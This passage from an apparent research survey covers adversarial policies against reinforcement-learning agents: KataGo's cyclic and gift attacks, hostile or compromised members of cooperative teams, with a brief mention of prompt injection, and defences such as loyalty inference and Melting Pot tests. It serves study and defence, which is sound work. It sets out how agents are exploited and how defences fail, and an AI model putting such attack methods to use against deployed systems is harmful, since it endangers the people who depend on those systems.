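Because the victim's policy is fixed, the victim is part of the environment and the attacker is the only learner. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore search for a best response. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

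Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents tampered with what the agent saw, for example by adding faint noise to its camera image. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car sees by stepping into the road, but can't edit single pixels or make a building disappear. Likewise, an adversarial policy can change what the agent sees only by acting in the environment they share.

### Simulated humanoids

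Gleave and colleagues took agents from earlier research, which controlled simulated robots in physical contests, and attacked them. These victims had trained by self-play against old versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In sumo wrestling, where a fallen player loses, the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal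 opponents did.

The attacker's particular movements mattered. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unusual opponents, but each won less than 1% of games. To find out how the attacker's movements worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value.

| Blocker | Wins when the runner sees it | Wins when the runner can't see it |
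|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

When the runner can see the blocker, it does better against a normal opponent but much worse against an adversarial one. The adversarial blocker barely got in the way, so it was winning through what the runner saw. Activity inside the victims' networks fits this explanation. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity that normal opponents produce. Under this model, the activity produced by the adversary was the least likely, slightly less so than that produced by random movement.

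Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker could no longer deal with the normal blocker, while one retrained against both did better but still lost to the normal blocker more often than it had before the extra training. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They used a different method, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner.

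### KataGo

The humanoids were clumsy by human standards, so they may have lost because they were weak players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) therefore targets a much stronger victim, KataGo, the best publicly available Go program. In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for superhuman play with recent networks.

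The attackers had somewhat more access than in the humanoid games. They could run the victim's network on any position, which let them predict its replies during their own search, but they still couldn't see its weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the same attacker.

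Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training compute. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. This "cyclic" attack also works against the unpatched program. It won every game when KataGo played without search, 97.3% at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. *Adversarial policies in Go* annotates one game in which KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

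These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. With colours assigned at random, the game is symmetric, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half its games against anyone, counting a draw as half a win. KataGo won 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, 47.3 percentage points short of that guarantee. A better attacker might find a larger gap.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play can miss such cycles because an agent that keeps beating recent versions of itself may never meet a weak-looking strategy that defeats it.

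### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against cyclic attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. By May 2023, KataGo had a new network that beat the original attacker in all 50 games using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring of stones.

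Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others, and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the victim | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from attack positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
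| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same victim | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same victim | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% of the compute used to train the victim. More search helps KataGo against some of these attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the cyclic attacker won 65% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536.

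In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. Each repaired victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had practised against, while keeping its defences against earlier attackers. But the attackers kept finding slightly different rings. People hardly notice the differences and can defend against every version equally easily, but KataGo's training on one version did not reliably carry over to the next.

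The third defence was to change the network's architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's creator, David Wu, had suggested that it judged groups by a local method that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this theory by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The program reached a professional standard but was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The researchers now think self-play itself is a likely cause, since an opponent with identical habits gives an agent little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

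Repairing a known fault takes less compute than finding one. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers used 18 times as much compute as training the victim to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program. But the defender has to find those attacks first, while an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of its victim's compute, although it failed almost completely once the victim did more search.

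### Attacks with a partial view

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on teams instead of single players, with attackers that could not always see their victims. The victims were predators that had learned to hunt together, and the attacker controlled the faster prey. Obstacles, distance or a patch of forest could hide the predators from the prey.

The method trains a separate policy for each number of predators a prey might see. With three predators there are four policies, for zero, one, two and three in view, and each prey switches between them as the count changes. Some counts are rare, so each policy also learns from experience gathered under similar counts.

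The attack cut the predators' performance to between 52% and 59% of its normal level. This measure combines how often the predators caught prey and how often they collided with it. Training the attack took 2.4% as long as training the victims. The attack worked even when the prey couldn't see the predators.

"Normal" here means chasing prey that move in a straight line until they hit something, so some of the drop could come from the adversarial prey simply being better at running away. But Ma and colleagues also tested the prey against hand-written predators. In one setting, with each predator hidden a quarter of the time, the trained predators caught the adversarial prey in 58% of games and the simple prey in 90%. The hand-written predators caught the adversarial prey slightly more often than the simple prey, 31% against 26%, which shows that the adversarial prey had learned to escape from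 the trained team in particular.

Five rounds of retraining did not remove the weakness, and continual small updates to the predators helped only a little. Ma and colleagues had more success when the victim picked from a pool of different policies. The pool made almost no difference against an attacker that had trained against all of its policies. When the attacker had trained against only a third of them, the attack was usually weaker, by up to 43%, though in a few settings it was stronger.

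### Defence in 2025 and 2026

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest replacing plain self-play with training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried two such methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter*: a league of competing agents, and policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly adds a best response to a mixture of the policies found so far. Both generally made agents harder to exploit than an agent trained in single-player mode. But a new opponent trained against each frozen agent eventually won more than half its games, so none of the agents had reached an equilibrium.

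The PATROL defence has a mathematical guarantee, but only for two-player zero-sum games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies settings with more parties, where the attacker works through neutral agents instead of the victim's opponent. It tests retraining and PATROL, among other defences, and concludes that existing techniques offer little protection.

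KataGo's training site added strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks later that year. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. These announcements are about playing strength, and there seems to be no published test of the new networks against freshly trained attackers. The earlier transformer's defeats are a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

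### Coordination agents as victims

All these victims had trained against opponents, in games where an exact equilibrium strategy would have protected them. Self-play only approximates an equilibrium, and the approximation can be very poor in positions that rarely come up in training. A coordination agent has even less protection, because it trains only with partners that share its payoff, and even an exact equilibrium does not necessarily protect it from a hostile partner.

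Such an agent is unlikely to resist attack better than KataGo did, but the Go and humanoid experiments don't test this. Lauffer and colleagues provide closer evidence. They paired a self-play Overcooked agent with a rational adversary, and its performance collapsed.

A low score is also weaker evidence of a fault in the agent when the game is cooperative. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative one, such as driving. When KataGo loses 97% of its games, it must be making mistakes, because some policy would lose no more than half. A Hanabi saboteur can reduce any team's score to zero, so a low score is evidence of a fault only if the damage exceeds what a hostile partner could inflict no matter what policy the agent used.

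Coordination agents will probably be harder to repair too. The runner could beat its attacker by ignoring it, but a Hanabi agent that ignores its partner's hints can't play the game. Coordination training teaches an agent to respond to what its partner does, and a hostile partner can exploit those responses. A perfectly robust Go policy also gives up nothing against an equally good opponent, whereas the safest policy in the lever game gives up most of the reward available with a friendly partner.

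### Specialised attackers and copied agents

These attacks are arguably not a great worry, because each attacker is built for one victim and needs a great deal of practice against it. The cyclic attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, and amateurs beat it easily. Zero-shot coordination assumes that partners are strangers, who can't have had this practice.

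An attacker with its own copy of the agent can break that assumption without the agent's developer knowing. It can practise privately against the copy for as long as it likes, while the deployed agent has no experience of playing against it. Ma and colleagues make this point about manufacturers of robots and drones, whose products may run the same policy for months between updates. An attack that works on one unit works on every unit with that policy.

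Deploying the same policy on many robots lets an attacker recover its training cost much faster, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an attacker costs $10,000 to train, succeeds in 80% of encounters and gains $5 per success. It earns an average of $4 per encounter, so it recovers its cost after 2,500 encounters. If it targets a single delivery robot that it meets ten times a day, this takes 250 days, and the developer may well have updated the robot by then. With 1,000 identical robots, each meeting the attacker's policy just as often, the time falls to six hours. A repair that halves the success rate would only increase it to twelve hours.

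An attacker also doesn't need access to a copy of the agent. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversarial policy's games and then used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page of the researchers' game records, reports that Pelrine beat a KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, but Shin had a two-stone head start, as 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. The comparison is loose because Shin faced a later version of KataGo, but knowing the weakness evidently helped more than being the world's top player.

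Using the same policy in every robot also helps the developer, since one update can repair them all, and known attacks are fairly easy to train against. However, the developer has to notice the attack first. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

The developer could instead give the robots different policies, so that an attacker who has practised against one is less prepared for the others. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this would help somewhat. But varying the policies suits a team of predators better than a coordination agent, because robots that must work with each other and the public can vary only in ways that preserve their shared conventions.

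## Hostile members inside a shared-reward team

The attackers in Ma and colleagues' tests controlled the prey, but an attacker can also control one of the predators. That predator then works against the shared reward while the others go on treating it as a teammate. Someone may have hijacked it or tampered with its sensors, or it may have been hostile from the start. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, also mention prompt injection, in which planted text changes what a language model does. Engineers call such a team member Byzantine, meaning that it keeps running and appears to work but may do anything.

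### Three channels of damage

A compromised member can withhold its work, send false signals, or steer its teammates into bad joint actions. Most experiments use StarCraft II, a combat video game in which each agent controls one unit and all units on a side share a reward for defeating the enemy.

A unit that hides leaves its side one short. This takes no skill and no knowledge of the teammates.

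False signals work because teammates read one another's movements. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) describes a compromised unit that advanced towards the enemy. Two teammates at half health took this to mean that help was coming and fell back to make the enemy chase them. Falling back would have been sensible if the advancing unit had been loyal, but here it exposed a badly wounded ally, which the enemy killed at once.

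Steering requires the attacker to plan for what its teammates will do together. If it draws half the squad onto a longer route, no single unit loses much from the detour, but the enemy can fight each half separately.

Any team does worse when a member stops working. Only false signals and steering exploit what agents learn from coordination training. An experiment is therefore evidence against that training only if the hostile member does more damage than an absent one would.

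### One compromised unit in five

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team of five StarCraft units to fight an enemy with the same five units. They then took over one unit, left the other four unchanged, and played 500 games for each method of choosing that unit's actions.

| How the compromised unit acts | Average team reward | Games won |
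|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action it rates worst for itself | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Has learned to minimise the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The learned attacker cuts the team's win rate from 99.8% to 0%, but most of that drop doesn't require manipulation, since a unit acting at random cuts it to 3.4%. Reward is more informative here because the win rate can barely fall further. The learned attacker lowers the team's reward by 10.61 points, and the random unit lowers it by 8.90, or 84% as much.

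The unit that takes its worst-rated action walks out of the enemy's sight and stays hidden until the game ends, so it is nearly equivalent to a missing teammate. Its team loses 9.48 points, which is 89% of the loss caused by the learned attacker. The learned attacker also hides at first, then returns to be killed when its team is nearly beaten. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates away, but behavior other than hiding can account for at most about a tenth of the damage.

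Their full attack made small changes to what the unit observed, chosen so that the unit's own policy would pick the harmful action. This did almost exactly as much damage as controlling the unit directly. The other four units therefore had a teammate whose policy was still meant to win but whose actions harmed the team. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tampers with one unit's observations on the same map and reports a larger loss of reward than from an earlier attack designed for cooperative teams.

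Which member the attacker picks also matters. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares choosing victims at random with letting a trained network choose them. The network's choices lowered performance by a further 11.5% on average in a foraging game and by about 6% in warehouse and StarCraft tasks. A fair control experiment should therefore replace the same member that the attacker takes over.

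### Adversarial minority influence

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to steer teammates. The attacker controls one agent and can't see inside the others' networks.

Let a be the attacker's action, b a teammate's next action, and s the situation, including what the other teammates are doing. A standard measure of influence is the mutual information

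I(a; b | s) = H(b | s) − H(b | s, a),

where H measures uncertainty. The trouble is that an attacker can increase this quantity by shrinking the last term, which it does by choosing actions that match what the teammate was going to do anyway. It then follows its teammates instead of leading them. Li and colleagues drop the last term and replace the first with a measure of how close the teammate's predicted action comes to a target action. A second learning agent, used only in training, picks a target for each teammate and learns by trial and error which combinations hurt the team most. The attacker's reward is r + λI′, where r is the harm to the team, I′ is the new influence measure and λ is a weight. With λ = 0, this is the attack that Gleave and colleagues used on simulated humanoids.

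In the physical test, ten small wheeled robots had learned to gather in one place, and the attacker controlled one of them. Under four rival attacks, the attacker drove off and the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine followed the attacker and gathered with it. This is good evidence that the attacker steered that robot, because nine robots can gather without a tenth. The effect is modest, though, and the reported score overstates it, because the attacker earns reward for the distance between all the robots and so gains something just by leaving.

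The attack beat its rivals in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one task, ten StarCraft marines, one of them the attacker, faced eleven enemies. The attacker split its squad into groups that reached the enemy at different times, and the surviving marines spread their fire over many enemies instead of killing them one by one. The attacker seems to have steered its teammates into these mistakes, but the team was already outnumbered, and the attacker's defection left nine marines against eleven. The experiment compared the attack with other attacks, not with a marine that acted randomly or was absent, so it is unknown how much of the damage came from steering.

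### Neutral bystanders

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) objects that the victims of the minority-influence attack may have failed either because the attacker influenced them or just because they lost an ally. In the paper's own experiments, making one team member act at random was enough to severely raise the failure rate. The paper gives no figure, but Lin and colleagues' randomly acting unit suggests how large the effect can be.

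The attackers are bystanders that belong to neither side, such as other cars on the road. They are rewarded when the victims fail. A neural network learns to divide this final reward among the individual steps, using only what the bystanders can see.

| Victims' task | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
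| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These teams have all their members, so lost contribution can't explain the drop. The mere presence of bystanders can't explain it either, at least in StarCraft, where the victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random. But bystanders can cause failure by obstructing the victims, without deceiving them. Three hostile cars can block a highway, for example, and the attackers were rewarded for damage and delay of any kind. Gleave and colleagues separated obstruction from deception in their humanoid games by hiding the attacker from the victim. If these victims failed just as often when they couldn't see the bystanders, the cause would be obstruction.

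### Weaknesses that cooperation methods add

Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, argue that methods which help agents learn to cooperate faster also give attackers more to exploit. One such method is the public belief, an estimate of hidden information that all agents share and update after every public action. If f is what the acting player privately knows, u its action, B the current belief and π̂ the policy everyone assumes it follows, the update is

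P(f | u, B) ∝ P(u | f, π̂) · P(f | B).

The weak point is π̂. Suppose two players each hold one of 12 items. Each player says one of 12 words and then requests a trade, and they score only if the requests match. Once word 7 means item 7, hearing it raises the listener's belief that the speaker holds item 7 from 1/12 to certainty. A player who holds item 3 but says word 7 therefore makes its partner certain of something false. A partner with no convention would have ignored the word and still had a one in twelve chance of guessing the item.

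Fujimoto and Pedersen trained agents on this game while distorting their belief estimates. After 1,000 episodes, nearly all the undistorted groups had found the best policy, but far fewer of the distorted groups had. The work is a preliminary draft, and its test differs considerably from facing a hostile teammate because the attacker had access to the agents' internals and shifted values between 0 and 1 by as much as 0.3 to 0.7.

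They make similar arguments, without experiments, about two other methods. In very large groups, agents often respond to the average of everyone's observations. If an attacker shifts the observations of 30 out of 100 agents by 0.1, the average moves by 0.03, and all 100 agents respond to it. Other methods classify a policy as cooperative or selfish according to whether a behaviour score crosses a threshold. An attacker could push agents' scores across that threshold so that the agents seem to be defecting. Any defence that looks for traitors has the same weakness, since a traitor may be able to make a loyal teammate look like one.

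### Training with a traitor in the team

Lin and colleagues suggest treating every agent as a potential adversary during training. A typical procedure has four steps.

1. At the start of each game, the algorithm decides at random whether the team has a traitor, and who it is.
2. The traitor acts at random or follows a policy trained to minimise the team's reward.
3. The others train to maximise the reward without knowing who the traitor is.
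4. The traitor trains again against the improved team, and the cycle repeats.

What a team learns depends heavily on how often a traitor appears in training. Suppose a squad can stand close together, which earns 20 points if everyone is loyal and 5 if there is a traitor, or stand apart, which earns 14 if everyone is loyal and 12 if there is a traitor. If half the training games have a traitor, standing close averages 12.5 points and standing apart averages 13, so the squad learns to stand apart and gives up 6 points in every game where everyone is loyal. If only 5% of games have a traitor, standing close averages 19.25 points and standing apart averages 13.9, so the squad learns to stand close and gets only 5 points whenever there is a traitor.

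### Inferring loyalty

The squad could do better by changing formation when it has reason to. Li and colleagues' Bayesian-game method gives each member a hidden type θ, loyal or compromised, fixed at the start of the game. Training with a traitor, as above, looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ min V_θ(π) ], with θ drawn from the prior p(θ),

where V is the team's expected reward and the minimum is over what a traitor might do. The Bayesian method replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability given everything the agent has observed so far.

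Say that 5% of teammates are traitors, and that a traitor leaves the group at a critical moment 60% of the time. A loyal teammate does so 6% of the time, by mistake. After one such departure, the probability of betrayal is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.06) = 0.030 / 0.087 ≈ 34%.

One suspicious departure makes the teammate seven times as likely to be a traitor, but the teammate is still probably loyal. Among 1,000 teammates, 30 traitors and 57 loyal members would make such a departure, so the probability of a traitor is 34%. The squad should stay close for now, because that is below the threshold of 6/13, or 46%. A second departure raises the probability to 84%, and the squad should then stand apart.

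This calculation treats honest mistakes as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose another 5% of teammates are loyal but have a faulty sensor that makes them wander off 60% of the time. After two departures, the probabilities are about 46% for a traitor, 46% for a faulty sensor and 8% for an ordinary loyal teammate. Further departures only bring the first two closer to 50% each, so they don't help the squad tell a traitor from a faulty sensor. The squad needs to make that distinction only if it can do something other than stand apart, such as warn the teammate to check its sensor.

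Li and colleagues treat malfunction and attack as the same type. A neural network learns to estimate each teammate's type from past games in which the type is known, because calculating the probabilities exactly with Bayes' rule would require the other agents' policies. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each finished team, with each member taken over in turn. One test had four marines against three, which is a better design than five against five because the three loyal marines could still win. The Bayesian team came close to the maximum reward under attack and did as well as a team that had been told who the traitor was. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including a teammate acting at random, it scored 25% more than the other methods in StarCraft and about 6% more in two simpler games.

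Li and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited time, the Bayesian policy does at least as well as one based on the prior. The proof assumes that the belief settles on the true type. That can't happen while a traitor acts loyal, as the dishonest sender in Sobel's model does until lying becomes worthwhile.

Sun and Wang show how little a team can learn from a traitor that is biding its time. In their model, a central planner announces everyone's actions, and hidden traitors may change their own part before acting. The planner sees only the result. Let v* be the best score any plan can guarantee, W the score the current plan guarantees, and m the score it is actually getting on average. Then

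v* − W = (v* − m) + (m − W).

For the squad with a traitor, v* is 12. If the squad stands close and the traitor cooperates, m is 20 and W is 5, so the equation becomes 7 = −8 + 15. The squad seems to be 8 points better off than it could guarantee, and it can't tell from what it observes that it could lose 15 points. Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can certify a team's security from such results alone. Their own algorithm learns plans whose average score approaches v* or better however the traitors behave, without trying to identify them.

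Ad hoc agents could add hostile types to their list of possible teammates. Fujimoto and colleagues propose extending these methods to adversaries and suggest that communication between agents could also help. They also want models of "openness", or how new agents enter the group. Newcomers make inference harder because they have no record. In the example above, if an agent with an 84% estimated probability of being a traitor could leave and return under a new name, that estimate would fall back to 5%. The proposal has not been tested in experiments.

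### Hidden-role games

Party games about traitors remove several of these difficulties. In *The Resistance: Avalon*, players vote on who goes on each mission. A third of the players, rounded up, secretly belong to a hostile team that wants the missions to fail. Its members generally know one another, and everyone knows the team's size and goal. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) converts the game into an equivalent zero-sum game and computes equilibria for versions with up to six players.

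In a five-player game, two players are hostile, so a loyal player initially gives each of the other four a 50% chance of being hostile. The rules forbid loyal players to sabotage a mission, so if a loyal player goes on a mission with one other person and it fails, the probability that the other person is hostile rises from 50% to 100%. In a StarCraft squad, equivalent evidence raised the probability only from 5% to 34%, because loyal units also make mistakes.

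Even in this clean case, information is hard to use. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who most of the hostile players are, but the hostile team also wins if it correctly identifies Merlin at the end. Merlin therefore has to help the loyal side without appearing to know too much.

### The price when everyone is loyal

The October 2025 study of neutral attackers tested several defences with and without an attack. CAMP defends against tampering with an agent's surroundings, and PATROL, mentioned in the previous section, is a game-theoretic defence for two-player contests.

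| Defence | Task | Success without attack, before and after | Success under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining against the attackers | StarCraft team | 95% → 35% | 0% → 80% |
| CAMP | Car at an intersection | 72% → 82% | 28% → 44% |
| CAMP | One marine against one | 100% → 100% | 4% → 6% |
| PATROL | One marine against one | 100% → 98% | 4% → 82% |
| PATROL, new attackers | One marine against one | 100% → 98% | 4% → 38% |

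Retraining helped the StarCraft team against the attackers it had met, but ruined its ordinary play. If a fraction h of games include those attackers, the retrained team wins more often only when

0.35(1 − h) + 0.8h > 0.95(1 − h), or h > 43%.

PATROL cost almost nothing, but more than half of its protection disappeared when the attackers retrained and changed in number.

Inferring loyalty should lose the team fewer points than always guarding against a traitor, because the team changes its play only when it becomes suspicious. In the squad example, a loyal teammate leaves the group at both of the first two critical moments in 0.36% of games. The squad then stands apart and loses 6 points, so its average loss is about 0.02 points per game, compared with 6 for a squad that always stands apart. Li and colleagues report that with loyal teammates their Bayesian team performed on par with one trained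 by the ordinary method, but they tested it with the kind of loyal teammates it had trained with. A loyal stranger with unfamiliar conventions would make many moves that such a team has seen only from traitors, which could make false alarms far more frequent.

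## Melting Pot tests of agents trained on shared reward

Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, pairs trained agents with agents they didn't train with, which may pursue different goals. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) compares agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on the group's average reward. The agents trained on average reward did worse overall, for reasons that differ from game to game.

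### The protocol

Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of ready-made agents that fill some of the player slots. Developers can train their own agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but those agents never meet the background population before the test, and their policies stay fixed during it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same division to language-model agents.

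Every player in a substrate has its own reward. The agents under test are called focal agents, and if there are m of them, their score is

(1/m) · Σ E[Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is player i's total reward and the sum covers only the focal agents.

Scenarios come in three main modes:

- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. This tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers.
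- In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents. This often tests whether an agent can fit in with other players' habits.
- In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of one focal agent. This exposes agents that depend on others to do a particular job. In one chemistry game, a group that had divided up the work averaged 237.9 points in training, but only 1.5 when all the players were copies of one member.

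Leibo and colleagues explain the need for several modes with the example of a carmaker that doesn't know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it.

Designers make a background agent by choosing a behaviour and training the agent directly on it, for example by rewarding it for every "defect" token it picks up. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and link them with a script. One such agent cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

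A low score in a Melting Pot scenario can result from a conflict of interest as well as from incompatible habits, whereas agents in common-payoff cross-play have no conflict of interest. Researchers can often identify the cause from the game's payoffs, but not from the score alone.

### Selfish and prosocial versions

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods: A3C, a standard one; V-MPO, a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several players. They trained a selfish version of each, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the average reward of all players. Prosocial training turns every substrate into a common-payoff game, although the test still measures individual rewards.

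The tests used 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and each agent trained for a billion steps. The researchers did not train prosocial versions for zero-sum games, where the average reward is always zero. They trained each version only once per substrate, so small differences may be due to chance.

To allow comparison across games, the scores in each scenario were rescaled so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was usually an agent that moved at random, and the best was usually an "exploiter" trained directly on that scenario. On this scale, the prosocial agents did worse overall than the selfish ones.

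### Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt substrate, eight players collect "stag" and "hare" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive payoffs based on their tokens. Two stag players get 4 each. A hare player gets 2 whatever the other does, and a stag player who meets a hare player gets 0. The game then removes the player with the lower payoff for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the player who fired the beam stays.

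Let q be the probability that the other player hunts stag. Hunting stag earns a player 4q on average and hunting hare earns 2, so a selfish player should hunt stag if q is above 1/2. A prosocial player cares about the pair's total payoff, which is

- 8q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 6q if it hunts stag
- 2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q if it hunts hare.

It should therefore hunt stag if q is above 1/4. Sharing rewards makes it easier for a group to settle on stag, but once everyone hunts stag, they get no more practice with hare players.

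The table shows average individual rewards. The "reciprocators" hunt stag until a partner hunts hare, and then hunt hare for the rest of the episode.

| Other players | A3C, selfish | A3C, prosocial | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, prosocial | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Stag players | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 29.8 | 18.1 |
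| Hare players | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 20.8 | 3.7 |
| Reciprocators | 39.3 | 24.0 | 40.4 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 25.7 |

The prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones, or better, with their training partners. Among hare players, they earned only 9% to 23% as much, and an agent moving at random earned 1.3.

Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Judging by the payoffs, lack of practice seems to have mattered more than exploitation. A hare player gets 2 whether or not the agent hunts stag, and its only gain when the agent does is that the game removes the agent instead of possibly removing the hare player. The prosocial objective also favors hunting hare when q is near 0, because that earns the pair 4 points, while hunting stag earns it 2. A prosocial agent that understood its partners would therefore have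 hunted hare.

The prosocial agents also scored lower among stag players, which lack of practice with hare players can't explain. The removal rule may explain it. Two stag players tie, so the one who fires first stays in the game and can earn more. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to fire first, but for an agent trained on the group's average reward, it makes little difference which of the two stays.

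### Games in which nobody gains from a mismatch

The prosocial agents had similar trouble in Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, they get 3 and 2. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 and 3, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Either match totals 5, so the choice of composer is an arbitrary convention for prosocial agents.

Selfish A3C scored 10.8 in training and 8.3 with seven strangers who always chose Bach, while prosocial A3C fell from 10.2 to 1.9. OPRE showed the same pattern. With strangers who always chose Stravinsky, none of the six versions scored above 2.3. The strangers also got nothing from a mismatch, so these low scores were failures to coordinate.

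In Pure Coordination, players collect tokens of three colours, and a match gives both players a reward of 1. Sharing rewards doesn't change which colour an agent should choose, but the prosocial versions did worse than their selfish counterparts. In the three scenarios where all seven strangers preferred the same colour, the prosocial versions averaged between 35% and 67% of the selfish versions' scores.

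Leibo and colleagues attribute part of the overall deficit to credit assignment, the problem of identifying which action earned a reward. If an agent's choice of colour turns a mismatch into a match, it and its partner each gain 1 point, which raises the average for eight players by 0.25. A match between two other players raises the average by the same amount, so the agent can't easily tell whether its own choice helped. It may also learn to be lazy, because it shares the reward for other players' work. Some prosocial agents may have scored badly simply because they had learned the game less well.

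### When strangers defect

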